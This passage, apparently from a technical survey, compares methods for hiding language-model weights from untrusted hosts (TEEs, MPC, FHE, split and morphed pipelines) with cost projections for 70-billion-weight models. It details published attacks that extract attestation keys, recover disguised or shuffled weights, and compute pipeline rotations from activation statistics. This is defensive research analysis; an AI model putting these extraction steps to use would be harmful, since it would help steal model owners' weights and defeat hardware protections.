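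TransLinkGuard has the same difficulty with fresh masks as *SLIP*. To calculate the effect of a new mask in Llama 3 8B, the TEE would need a 224-megabyte weight matrix, according to Saini and colleagues. Some TEEs have 128 megabytes of memory or less. Others have enough memory but multiply by the matrix too slowly, so designers are tempted to combine a few masks whose effects they have calculated in advance.

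*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) selects the components to protect by how much they would help a thief. The system uses Intel SGX, a TEE for individual applications, and an unprotected GPU. The paper describes the division between them in two different ways. The abstract assigns nonlinear functions, attention projections and feed-forward transformations to the TEE, and other matrix products to the GPU in encrypted form. A later table also puts the attention and feed-forward matrices in the TEE, but assigns the activation functions to the GPU. Either way, the TEE seems to do much more of the heavy arithmetic than in the designs above.

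Nayan and colleagues tested the system on a modified Llama 2 with only four layers. Their attacker had ordinary user access to the device, queried the model, and trained a smaller one to imitate it. The imitation matched 83% of the original's tokens without the defences and 56% with them. The drop probably came from a defence that slightly randomises the model's outputs, since moving a calculation into a TEE does not change the outputs. The test did not measure how well the system resists a host who inspects the GPU's memory.

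### What the hardware must guarantee

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the weights only if nobody outside can read or alter its memory. It must also run the code the owner approved and generate unpredictable masks. Its timing and power consumption must not reveal secrets either. Saini et al. and Zhou et al. both exclude such side channels from their analyses.

The owner also needs evidence that a remote TEE is genuine before sending it any secrets. Processors provide this through attestation, in which the chip signs a statement describing the software it has loaded. The owner checks the signature against keys from the manufacturer, and so must also trust the manufacturer. An attacker who obtains a signing key can produce a valid statement for an unprotected machine and wait for the owner to send the weights.

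An owner who accepts these risks may not need to divide the model. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notes that Intel, AMD and Nvidia now offer hardware that aims to protect entire virtual machines or GPUs. The owner can send encrypted weights to such a machine, check its attestation and then release the decryption key. Inside the protected area, the GPU works on the decrypted weights without masking or otherwise disguising them.

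Confidential computing already works for large systems. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measures the performance of training and inference with seven production models on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs in confidential mode. It assumes the hardware is secure and does not test this.

Researchers published several attacks on trusted hardware in 2025 and 2026. Some require access to the machine's memory modules. TEE.fail, from October 2025, records the traffic between the processor and its memory using a device whose parts cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys, and showed that an attacker could use the stolen keys to run AI workloads without the protection of Nvidia's confidential mode.

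A physical attacker can also tamper with memory, not just passively record it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that discards selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. Encryption does not prevent this, because old data still decrypts correctly. They used the attack to forge attestation reports on Intel's hardware.

Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious cloud host could alter the firmware that starts the machine, then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD has released firmware updates to counter the attack. Genuine attestation can also mislead the owner. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports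 on an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server but ends up sending its encrypted data to a malicious one.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel and AMD both consider tampering with the memory connection to be outside what their TEEs protect against, and Intel cannot repair its memory encryption with a processor update. Few people can install a tampering device in a well-guarded data centre, but a host whom the model's owner distrusts may have the machine in their own building, where they could install one.

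Dividing the model between a TEE and a GPU offers little extra protection against a host that can break into the TEE, because the host would get the hidden part or the key to the disguise, and it already has everything else. When the hidden part stays on the owner's own server, as *SLIP* also allows, no attack on the host's hardware can reach it, and the owner can stop serving a host that behaves suspiciously. But the host needs a connection to that server for every answer, and the two machines must exchange activations over the network at each split layer.

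## What does each approach cost for a large model?

A model with 70 billion weights, running unprotected on a single server, takes tens of milliseconds to produce a token, according to Das and colleagues. At that rate, an answer of 300 tokens, a little over 200 words, takes roughly ten seconds. The same answer would take between several hours and several weeks with published cryptographic methods, and probably about a minute in a pipeline of volunteers' machines that keep transforming their stages. These methods differ in what they protect, and most of the cryptographic systems leave the weights readable on the server.

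### Why the published figures don't line up

Das and colleagues examined 62 systems that run transformers privately, from papers published between 2022 and July 2026. For each system they recorded the model, the secrets it protects, the attacker it assumes, how far it alters the model, and what the reported time includes. They checked all 1,891 pairs for compatibility on eight points. A pair fails, for example, if only one of the two systems relies on a third machine that never colludes, or if only one reported time includes the preparation phase. They marked a point as unknown if a paper didn't give the information.

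Only 395 pairs had similar workloads. Of these, 277 also altered the model to a similar degree, and 58 of those also matched in their attackers, protected secrets and scope of measurements. Only one pair matched on all eight points: NEXUS, which runs a model entirely under FHE, and Euston, which reimplemented NEXUS to compare the two. Even these two papers differ in whether they include the client's preparation in the total time. If every unknown point counts as a match, 93 pairs pass, which is still under 5% of all pairs.

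A faster system is weak evidence of a better protocol. Improved cryptography contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but in every one of them something else also changed, such as the model, the hardware or the accounting.

The largest ordinary model in the audit with conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights. Iron reached 0.34 billion in 2022, Puma 7 billion in 2023 and Sigma 13 billion in 2024, and no later system protected a larger ordinary model. CryptoMoE ran a model with 16.4 billion weights, but each token uses only about 2.8 billion of them. FLUTE ran one with 70 billion but encrypted only part of it.

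### From 13 billion weights to 70 billion

To project costs for larger models, Das and colleagues assumed that each cost grows in proportion to P^β, where P is the number of weights. For Sigma, they fitted β to measurements on models with 124 million to 13 billion weights. For systems with only one large measurement, they chose β by reasoning about how the computation grows.

The table covers Sigma, Puma, NEXUS on four A100 GPUs, and BumbleBee, a client–server system that combines homomorphic encryption with MPC.

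| System | Cost per token | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, online phase only | Time | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| | Traffic | 12–19 GB | 58 GB | 188 GB |
| | Keys from the dealer | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| Puma, fast local network | Time | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| | Traffic | 2.1 GB | 21 GB | 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | Time | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
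| | Traffic | 5.6 GB | 18 GB | 43 GB |
| NEXUS, share of a batch of 32 | Time | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS, single query | Time | 28 min (calculated) | 4 h | 23 h |

At these rates, the 300-token answer from a 70-billion-weight model would take 9.6 hours with Sigma, not counting preparation. It would take 5.6 days with Puma, 29 days with BumbleBee and 50 days with NEXUS. Sigma's total may be too high, because the projection includes a full pass through the model for each token. A version that stored its work on earlier tokens could do less computation for each new one.

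The projections are accurate enough to give orders of magnitude. When Das and colleagues fitted Sigma's curve only to models of up to 7 billion weights, it predicted the time for 13 billion to within 8%. But 70 billion is more than five times the size of the largest model they had data for, and 405 billion is 31 times. Small differences between systems mean little when projected so far beyond the data. For example, BumbleBee sends more than twice as much data as Puma at the published sizes but slightly less at 70 billion, because the projection increases Puma's traffic tenfold and BumbleBee's only about threefold.

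### Keys, bandwidth and batches

Sigma's main obstacle is the preparation. The dealer has to send 1.4 terabytes of keys for every token of a 70-billion-weight model, which takes about 20 minutes on a 9.4-gigabit connection. The online calculation takes less than two minutes. The whole answer would need 420 terabytes of keys, which would take about four days to deliver.

The dealer can send keys in advance, but the machines can use each key only once. Huang and colleagues simulated a system of this kind running a small image classifier over a slow long-distance connection. It handled about 6 queries a second while it had keys in stock and 0.4 once they ran out.

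Network traffic also limits speed. For a model with 70 billion weights, the interactive systems in the table would send 18 to 58 gigabytes per token. On a 100-megabit connection, each token would take 24 to 77 minutes, so the 300-token answer would take 5 to 16 days even if the machines calculated instantly.

Huang and colleagues found that data transfer charges make up most of the price of MPC in a commercial cloud. At the rate they used, $0.02 per gigabyte, the traffic for the answer would cost about $125 with Puma. With Sigma it would cost about $8,700, nearly all of it for keys.

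NEXUS sends little data, but its better figure, 7.6 minutes per token, is the time for a batch of 32 queries divided by 32. Batching makes the service cheaper to run, but each customer still waits about four hours for the whole batch to produce each token, and 50 days for the answer.

### How far apart are the machines?

Huang and colleagues compared the methods under the same conditions, which is almost never possible using published results. They ran BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, on a 128-token input. Their local network carries a gigabyte a second with almost no delay. Their slow long-distance network carries 70 megabytes a second, with a round-trip delay of 70 milliseconds.

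| Method | Local network | Slow long-distance network |
|---|---|---|
| MPC with ordinary secret shares, including preparation | 9.1 s | 243 s |
| Sigma, online phase | 2.3 s | 47 s |
| Sigma, including preparation | 24 s | 301 s |
| FHE (NEXUS) | 149 s | 149 s |

The FHE times are partly estimates, because the largest layer needs about 112 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than the test machine had. On the local network, FHE is by far the slowest method. Over a long distance, it is faster than both kinds of MPC unless the keys for Sigma are already in place.

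The long-distance column matters more to a model's owner. MPC hides the weights only if the machines' operators don't collude, and Huang and colleagues consider that hard to guarantee when one provider runs all the machines in one place. Puma's projected 27 minutes per token is for a 20-gigabit local network. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so a protocol with 100 rounds per layer would spend more than nine minutes per token just waiting for messages over a connection with a 70-millisecond delay. For 300 tokens, the wait would be almost two days.

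Large batches spread this waiting time over many queries. On a fast long-distance connection, processing 128 inputs together raised the throughput of ordinary MPC on BERT-Base 51-fold. Batching helps a company that analyses documents overnight more than someone waiting for a reply.

Future hardware will probably favour FHE, since processors improve faster than long-distance connections. But according to Huang and colleagues, FHE would still struggle to match Sigma's online phase even if computation sped up 100 times more than communication. FHE also used the most energy in most of their tests.

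### Newer results for FHE

Several systems from 2026 run Llama 3 8B under FHE much faster than the projections for NEXUS. The times below are for processing a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens and producing the first token of the answer.

| System | One H100 GPU | Eight H100 GPUs | Fastest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 366 s | – | 366 s on one H100 |
| *Cerium* | 370 s | 62 s | 43 s on eight B200s |
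| TurboFHE | 95 s | 25 s | 22 s on eight RTX PRO 6000s |

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that decides how to divide the encrypted calculation among GPUs. This test used a reimplementation of a method that Park and colleagues published in January 2026. The paper cites 116 seconds on one GPU and 20 seconds on eight for the original implementation, so the compiler's automatic division comes close to the speed of Park and colleagues' specialised one.

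Park and colleagues also handle longer texts by letting the customer leave any public part of the prompt unencrypted. Fan and colleagues cite a time of 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090s for a 4,096-token input to Llama 2 7B, with only the last 128 tokens encrypted.

On four A100s, *Cerium* is 86 times as fast as an estimate for NEXUS scaled to the same prompt length. But the same prompt takes 0.02 seconds without encryption on a single B200, so encrypted inference takes about 2,000 times as long, even on eight B200s. Encrypted inference also needs more memory, because the server has to encode the weights in a much bulkier form before multiplying them by encrypted activations. The encoded weights of Llama 3 8B would fill 112 terabytes, which *Cerium* compresses to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns.

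Polynomial approximations may also make the model's answers worse. In an unencrypted test by Fan and colleagues, the approximations raised perplexity only from 12.67 to 12.79. They don't report perplexity for the encrypted model, though three encrypted runs on one prompt all produced the expected next token.

Yu and colleagues designed Cachemir for generating the tokens after the first. It stores encrypted results from earlier tokens, so each step processes only the newest one. With Cachemir, Llama 3 8B takes 97 seconds per token on one A100 as the text grows from a 64-token prompt to 512 tokens. At that rate, the remaining 299 tokens of a 300-token answer would take about eight hours. Bootstrapping accounts for more than half of that time.

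If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a 70-billion-weight model would take 14 minutes per token and almost three days for the answer. That is about 17 times as fast as the projection for a single NEXUS query, with a quarter as many GPUs. The estimate may still be optimistic, because Yu and colleagues added up separate timings for the parts of a layer. The encoded weights fill hundreds of gigabytes and the GPU has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so a complete run could lose time moving weights in and out.

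Fan and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of how long a prompt would take if the weights were encrypted too. In one layer, multiplying unencrypted weights by encrypted activations takes 5.3 seconds for about 28 billion products. The attention step multiplies encrypted numbers by each other and takes 0.8 seconds for about 134 million products, or about 30 times as long per product. If encrypting the weights slowed the multiplications by weights by the same factor, the 128-token prompt would take about an hour and a half instead of six minutes.

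Applying this factor to Cachemir's weight products suggests that a 70-billion-weight model would take about 23 days to produce the answer. This estimate is very rough because it combines figures from two systems on different hardware, and a method designed for large encrypted matrices might be faster. The encrypted weights would take up 17.5 terabytes at the 250 bytes per weight calculated earlier.

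### The price of catching cheats

The times given so far assume that every party follows the protocol. Mosformer and SMASH are among the few systems in the audit that protect against malicious parties, but Das and colleagues do not project costs for either.

Authentication tags roughly double storage and computation. If they also doubled the total time, Puma would take about 11 days to produce its answer instead of 5.6. Mosformer's fast online phase suggests a smaller increase, but Mosformer's comparison with semi-honest systems leaves out preparation. Sigma also uses function secret sharing, and its keys show how large the omitted preparation can be. It is therefore still unclear how much malicious security would add to the total resources needed to run a 70-billion-weight model.

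### What morphing adds to a pipeline

Long and colleagues estimate that when a UPM answers queries, a morphing step every 30 seconds adds 3% to latency, 0.1% to bandwidth use and 10% to GPU memory use. For training, they put the overhead at 1.6% in time and less than 1% in memory.

These percentages add to the delay of running a pipeline over the internet, where each token must pass through every stage before the next can start. At 6 tokens a second, Long's 2024 figure for Petals on a model of this size, the 300-token answer takes 50 seconds instead of ten, and a 3% overhead adds another 1.5 seconds. A current network may be faster.

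The machines in a pipeline exchange very little data to produce an answer. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192, so in a 16-bit format each stage sends the next about 16 kilobytes per token, or 5 megabytes for 300 tokens. Puma's machines would exchange about 6 terabytes for the same 300 tokens.

The 3% figure comes to 0.9 seconds over a 30-second interval. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so this would be about 0.056 seconds per layer if they morphed one after another. If the layers were on separate machines, they could morph at the same time, and the pause would be about 0.2% of the interval. The 3% may also include multiplication by the extra matrices for normalisation and skip connections, which slows every token even when no layer is morphing.

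Larger models will probably have a higher overhead. To generate a random rotation, a participant has to make thousands of random directions perpendicular to one another, and the work grows with the cube of the model's width. Going from a width of 2,048 to 8,192 multiplies the work by 64. If 0.056 seconds is right for one layer of the small model, a layer of Llama 3 70B would take about 3.6 seconds. A participant with four layers would need 14 seconds for each step, or 48% of a 30-second interval. That overhead would lengthen the 50-second answer to about 75 seconds. These times are estimates based on the published percentage.

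Participants could generate the transforms in advance, since they don't depend on the weights, but the work of applying them also grows with the cube of the width. Participants could also morph less often. With a step every ten minutes, the same 14 seconds would be only 2.4% of the time, but a thief who has to collect every stage within three consecutive steps would have half an hour instead of 90 seconds.

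The bandwidth figure also depends on the connection. A transform of width 2,048 is 17 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. For that to be 0.1% of the traffic, the two stages would have to exchange 17 gigabytes every 30 seconds, far more than a home connection can carry. At a width of 8,192, one transform would be 268 megabytes and take 21 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second. Participants could instead send a short random seed from which both sides generate the same matrix.

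The memory overhead should stay near 10%, because the extra matrices and the ordinary weights both grow roughly with the square of the width.

None of these figures includes the checks a UPM needs to confirm that participants send valid activations. The simplest check is to have a second machine repeat each stage's work, which would double the computation. Verification against a malicious participant could therefore add much more overhead than morphing does.

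The split design in *SLIP* has a different bottleneck, which is the messages that the owner's trusted machine and the host must exchange for each split matrix. The owner of a 70-billion-weight model would split 175 of its 560 matrices if they kept the proportion used in the simulation. With a 70-millisecond delay for each exchange, the answer would take about an hour. It would take less time if matrices with the same input shared an exchange, and the delay would be negligible if both machines were in the same data centre.

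### Training

Training requires a backward pass as well as a forward one, and the weights change after every step. Most cryptographic work therefore only fine-tunes small parts of existing models, such as the final matrix in the system of Kanpak and colleagues. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a server and its clients adapt a language model together. Most of the weights stay fixed, and the server sends the clients secret shares of the rest. Function secret sharing makes the system 2.2 times as fast as a version built on an older MPC framework and cuts its traffic to a quarter. With an accuracy loss of up to 1%, it is 5.4 times as fast and needs a twentieth of the traffic. These gains are measured against another secure system, so they are of little help in estimating how much more time and traffic it needs than ordinary training.

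The FHE results suggest why nobody trains a language model from scratch under FHE. TurboFHE needs 22 seconds on eight GPUs to process 128 tokens with an 8-billion-weight model. The GPT-2 experiments with UPMs used 1.9 billion training tokens, which is very few for a modern language model. At TurboFHE's speed, the forward passes alone for that many tokens would take about 80 years of GPU time. The server would also have to encode the weights again after each update, and it could still read them.

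The case for partition is stronger in training. Node0 has trained a model of nearly that size with a plain pipeline. Long and colleagues estimate that morphing would add only 1.6% to the time, but they tested smaller models, so the figure may not hold at this size.

### One answer, different guarantees

The table compares the approaches for a 300-token answer from a 70-billion-weight model. All times for protected models are projections or estimates, and those for MPC and FHE assume semi-honest parties.

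| Approach | Who cannot read the full weights | What the secrecy depends on | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unprotected server | The customer | An honest host | About 10 s | Text only |
| Plain pipeline | Any single participant | Nobody collecting all the stages | 50 s | 5 MB between each pair of stages |
| UPM | Any single participant | Nobody collecting all the stages within three time steps or repairing mismatched ones cheaply | 50–75 s | 5 MB between each pair of stages, plus transforms |
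| *SLIP* | The host | The exposed weights being of little use | Up to an hour over the internet | Activations for each split matrix |
| Sigma | The customer | An honest dealer | 9.6 h, plus 4 days to deliver keys | 17 TB, plus 420 TB of keys |
| FHE with readable weights (Cachemir) | The customer | An honest host, and noise that reveals nothing | 3 days | Little |
| Puma | Each of the three machines | No two machines colluding | 5.6 days on a local network | 6.3 TB |
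| FHE with encrypted weights | The host | The key holders not decrypting the model | About 3 weeks (very rough) | Little, after 17.5 TB of encrypted weights |
| BumbleBee | The customer | An honest host | 29 days | 5.4 TB |

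## Can the hidden or mismatched parts be recovered?

Dividing or disguising a model adds far less work than encrypting it, but the protection lasts only until someone finds a way to undo it with little computation. Researchers have done this for most of the published schemes that disguise weights from an untrusted GPU. Nobody appears to have published a comparable break of UPMs, but the only reported attacks on them are those their designers tried.

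### Directions that survive the disguise

Companies often make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, or training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning changes the weights very little. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues treated each column of a weight matrix as an arrow and measured how far fine-tuning had turned it, using cosine distance, which is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. The average distance between a private column and the public column it came from was 0.0006. The distance to the next most similar public column was 0.80.

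Reordering the columns or multiplying them by secret numbers leaves these directions intact. The earlier matrix with rows (6, 4) and (4, 6) also has columns (6, 4) and (4, 6). Suppose the public model's columns are (6.1, 3.9) and (4.1, 5.8). The owner swaps the private columns and multiplies them by 5 and 2, so the GPU receives (20, 30) and (12, 8). But (20, 30) points almost the same way as (4.1, 5.8), and (12, 8) almost the same way as (6.1, 3.9), so a thief can put the columns back in order. Comparing their lengths with those of the public columns then gives the approximate multipliers. Because the thief can match columns by direction, there is no need to try the astronomical number of possible column orders in a real matrix.

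The attack, called ArrowMatch, finishes by training the restored model on a few examples that the thief has labelled by querying the protected one. These amount to less than 1% of the owner's training data. Wang and colleagues used ArrowMatch against five schemes (SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet) on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two sizes of GPT-2. Where they measured the matching, it put more than 99% of the columns back in the right place. On GPT2-XL, the largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, the copies classified sentence sentiment correctly about 95% of the time, the same as the original. The public model, trained on the same examples without using the disguised weights, was correct 67% of the time.

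ArrowMatch needs a public parent model, and Wang and colleagues accept that simple disguises may be enough for a model trained from scratch. A fine-tuned model might also be a poor fit for *SLIP*, which keeps the largest components of each split matrix on a trusted machine. The corresponding components of the public model would probably be close to the hidden ones, so a thief could use them as substitutes. The exposed weights would then be very useful, even if the protocol leaked nothing.

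### Repairs and further attacks

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each. It also rescales and reorders the columns. The TEE can undo the addition with little computation, since it only has to multiply the activations by a single vector. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch's copies were on average 1.10 times as accurate as copies made without the disguised weights, compared with 1.65 times for the best earlier scheme on each task. On a machine with Intel SGX, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, 4.3 seconds with the same division of work but no disguise, and 23.3 seconds entirely inside the TEE.

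The paper also claims a cryptographic basis for ArrowCloak. It expresses the recovery of the weights as a case of learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations with random errors added. Many encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of this problem. But the argument implies only that someone who could solve learning with errors could break ArrowCloak. A security proof would have to show the converse, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. An easier attack may exist, because ArrowCloak's secrets have a simple structure that the general problem lacks.

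*LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, proposes another repair, which covers every weight with a low-rank mask. It builds the masks for all layers from a few shared factors, which reduces the secure memory needed from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. The paper reports a relative model-stealing accuracy of 0.94, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier schemes. Average latency is 1.49 times the baseline, compared with 112 times when the whole model runs in the TEE.

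In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues broke the weight disguises of both ArrowCloak and LoRO. Their attack works because a low-rank mask changes a matrix in only a few directions. In the earlier example, a mask with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2) gave the GPU a matrix with rows (9, 5) and (10, 8). Twice the first row minus the second is (8, 2), and the original rows, (6, 4) and (4, 6), give the same result. The mask has no effect on this combination, so half of the matrix's information is exposed. In BERT-Base, where a column has 768 numbers, a mask of rank 2 leaves 766 directions exposed.

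The thief still has to find out which directions the mask affects. Both schemes change their masks regularly, which helps the thief because each change gives the GPU another version of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues needed only four versions to separate the weights from the masks, and they conclude that changing the masks more often can make such a scheme weaker.

They tested the attack on ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights. As in *Game of Arrows*, the thief knew the public parent model and had up to 1% of the training data. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies:

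| What the thief had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public model only | 62.5% |
| Weights disguised by NNSplitter (a few altered weights) | 90.5% |
| Weights disguised by TSQP (rescaled columns) | 90.5% |
| Weights disguised by TransLinkGuard (reordered columns) | 90.6% |
| Weights disguised by LoRO (low-rank mask) | 90.6% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak (low-rank mask, rescaling and reordering) | 90.3% |
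| Weights disguised by all four methods together | 90.0% |
| The undisguised weights | 91.1% |

Training directly on the disguised weights gave only about 40%, which was worse than starting from the public model. Designers who test only this obvious approach can therefore easily conclude that their scheme is secure.

Zhou and colleagues suggest mixing the columns together, and likewise the rows, so that no original direction remains. This lowered the copies' average accuracy to 62%, about the same as for copies made without the disguised weights. Running time was similar to ArrowCloak's. They tested the new defence only against the existing attack, not one adapted to it, and do not claim that it is secure in general.

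*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also mixes the columns, using small blocks of reflections followed by random permutations. The transformed activations can pass through several disguised layers before the TEE is needed, which makes the system up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier disguises. The paper claims robust security. Zhou and colleagues did not test SLIM, and their attack would not apply directly because it relies on columns that keep their directions. The record of ArrowCloak and LoRO is a reason to wait for attacks designed for SLIM before accepting that claim.

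### Masks from a small stock

Some schemes that mask activations have a different weakness, which attackers can exploit without a public parent model. These schemes combine a few stored masks instead of calculating the effect of a new one each time. Saini and colleagues showed in February 2026 that such combinations aren't random enough.

Suppose the TEE stores only one mask, (58, 71), and adds different multiples of it to the activations (3, 2), working modulo 101. Adding it once gives (61, 73), and adding it twice gives (18, 43). For both messages, 71 times the first number minus 58 times the second is 97, the same as for the unmasked (3, 2), even though the messages look unrelated. This combination cancels every multiple of the mask, so each message reveals something about its activations.

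Storing more masks leaves fewer combinations exposed, but the stock is always small compared with the number of activations. If a system combines 50 stored masks to protect 4,096 numbers, 4,046 dimensions remain unprotected. The host can identify them by collecting enough messages.

In TransLinkGuard, a host that can cancel the masks can compare the activations before and after the TEE reorders them. This reveals the secret order, which the host can use to recover the disguised weights. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They report that the attack also scales to models with 405 billion weights.

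They used the same idea to defeat the integrity checks in SOTER and TSQP. Both systems mix the real inputs with test inputs whose correct results the TEE already has. SOTER makes each test by combining ten stored inputs. A host that can recognise these combinations can return correct results for the tests and tamper with the rest.

Fresh masks avoid this weakness but move much of the computation back to the TEE. The fast simulation of *SLIP* did not use them, so it has the same weakness.

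### Why shuffling the activations fails

Some MPC systems avoid the slow protocols for softmax, GELU and normalisation by revealing the activations to the customer, who applies these functions without encryption and sends the results back as shares. This makes inference tens of times faster. But a customer who sees what enters and leaves a weight matrix can solve linear equations for the weights. The server therefore shuffles the activations before revealing them, using a new random order for every query, and 100 numbers have about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders.

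Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, recovered the weights anyway. Shuffling moves the numbers without changing them. Suppose a customer makes two queries that produce almost the same activations, and receives

(2.41, −0.87, 0.33, 1.52) and (0.34, 1.51, −0.88, 2.40).

The orders are different, but 2.41 clearly belongs with 2.40 and −0.87 with −0.88. The customer can rearrange the second list to match the first, and do the same for any number of further queries, even if each query uses a fresh order.

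The customer never learns the true order and doesn't need it. Once all the lists are in the same order, solving the equations gives the weight matrix with its rows and columns rearranged. If the rearrangement is consistent from layer to layer, the copied network gives the same answers as the original.

The queries have to be similar enough for the numbers to match, but different enough to provide new equations. This is difficult with text, because replacing even one word usually changes the activations a lot. Li and colleagues instead used the small random errors that arise when MPC machines cut off excess digits after a multiplication. These errors make the activations differ slightly between queries.

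They tested the attack on Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million weights, and on GPT-2. The mean squared error after matching was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, and the recovered weights differed from the originals by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² in the paper's measure. The queries cost about a dollar. Both models are small, but the attack exploits a basic property of shuffling that also holds for larger models.

### The same input at two times

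A random rotation hides more than a shuffle because it mixes all the numbers in an activation vector, so a thief can't match them one by one. But someone who sees the same activations before and after they are rotated can still calculate the rotation.

In a UPM, this would give a thief the bridge matrix needed to connect stages copied at different times. If X is a table of activations recorded at the boundary at the first time, and X′ is the table for the same inputs at the second time, then

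X′ = XB,

where B is the bridge matrix. Long and colleagues point out that the thief can solve this for B if X has enough independent rows.

In the two-by-two UPM example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the activations (1, 2) and (3, 1) at time 0. At time 2, the same inputs produce (−2, −1) and (−3, 1). These pairs give four equations for the four entries of B, so B has rows (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). In Llama 3.2 1B, the thief would need 2,048 independent activation vectors, one per token, so two texts of 1,024 tokens might be enough. With a bridge for every boundary, the thief could connect stages copied at any time. Long and colleagues accept that this would bring the excludability ratio close to zero.

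Long and colleagues first argue that the same input is very unlikely to pass through the thief's machines both times, because the network serves many queries and distributes them at random. A thief who also controlled an earlier stage could get around this by sending the same invented activations both times. To detect this, Long and colleagues propose comparing each machine's activations with those from earlier times and from other copies of the same stage. Invented activations would probably stand out, and the network could expel the machine before the thief could send them again. They report no experiment testing how well this detection works.

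This defence does not address a thief who is also a customer and submits the same prompt twice. In a model like Llama, the activations for a token depend only on that token and those before it, so the same prompt produces the same activations both times, apart from the transforms and rounding errors. Since these activations are genuine, a check for unusual ones would not flag them. The thief might not have to send any prompts, because many conversations with a commercial model begin with the same standing instructions.

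The prompt would still have to reach the thief's machine both times, which is less likely the more copies of each stage there are. The thief would also have to recognise the prompt among other traffic. Rotations preserve the length of every activation vector, so the thief could identify it by the sequence of lengths. This objection is theoretical, and Long and colleagues did not test it.

### Retraining the mismatched stages

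A thief who can't calculate the bridges can retrain the mismatched stages instead. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B. The stitched model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20, close to the original's 19, took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch, which gives an excludability ratio of about 0.6.

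Reaching a perplexity of 17 took a larger share of compute, about 80% of what a new model needed. The new model took 20 billion tokens, so the stolen weights saved the thief only about 4 billion. Long and colleagues ran the experiment both with Meta's published weights and with a version they had trained on the same web text they used for the repair. When the transforms also stretched the activations slightly, reaching 17 took about as much compute as starting from scratch.

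These figures depend on how the thief trains the model. Long and colleagues searched for a good learning rate, but they do not report keeping the copied weights fixed and training only the bridges. Llama 3.2 1B has 15 boundaries between its layers, and each bridge has about 4.2 million entries, so the thief would have to find about 63 million numbers instead of a billion. Training might not be faster, since with 15 wrong rotations it may be hard to tell how to correct any one of them. But this is an obvious attack to try before treating 60% as a lower limit.

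The number of boundaries probably matters too. The experiment made every layer a separate stage, whereas the middle stages of Pluralis-8B had four layers each. With four-layer stages, Llama 3.2 1B would have only three mismatched boundaries. Long and colleagues report that with few mismatches, the best learning rate was close to the usual one for fine-tuning, while with many it was closer to the rate for training from scratch. They give compute figures only for the case with many mismatches, so a network with longer stages may be easier to repair than the 60% figure suggests.

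### Could statistics reveal the rotation?

Neither the equal-activation attack nor the fine-tuning attack uses the overall distribution of activations, which any participant can observe. Even a thief who never sees the same input twice sees many inputs of the same general kind. The activations at a boundary vary more in some directions than in others, and a rotation changes those directions but not the amount of variation along each.

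The covariance matrix describes the pattern. If x is an activation vector, written as a row, and m is the average of all such vectors, the covariance C is the average of (x − m)ᵀ(x − m). Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another along which the activations vary independently, in the sense of having no correlation. Its eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. After an orthogonal bridge B, the activations have the mean mB and the covariance

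C′ = BᵀCB.

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as C, and B turns each eigenvector v into vB. A thief could therefore calculate both covariances, match the eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues, and find the rotation that takes one set to the other.

Take a boundary with only two activations. At the first time, they have the mean (2, 1), a variance of 9 in the direction (1, 0) and a variance of 1 in the direction (0, 1). The network then applies the bridge from the earlier example, with rows (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). At the second time, the thief observes different inputs from the same source and calculates

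m′ = (−2.2, 0.4), C′ = rows (6.12, −3.84) and (−3.84, 3.88).

The eigenvalues of C′ are again 9 and 1. The eigenvector for 9 is (0.8, −0.6), and the one for 1 is (0.6, 0.8). Either eigenvector can be negated, so (−0.8, 0.6) is equally valid for 9. The two choices of sign for each eigenvector give four possible bridges.

The mean settles the signs. At the first time, its component in the high-variance direction was 2. At the second time, its component along (0.8, −0.6) is

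−2.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = −2.

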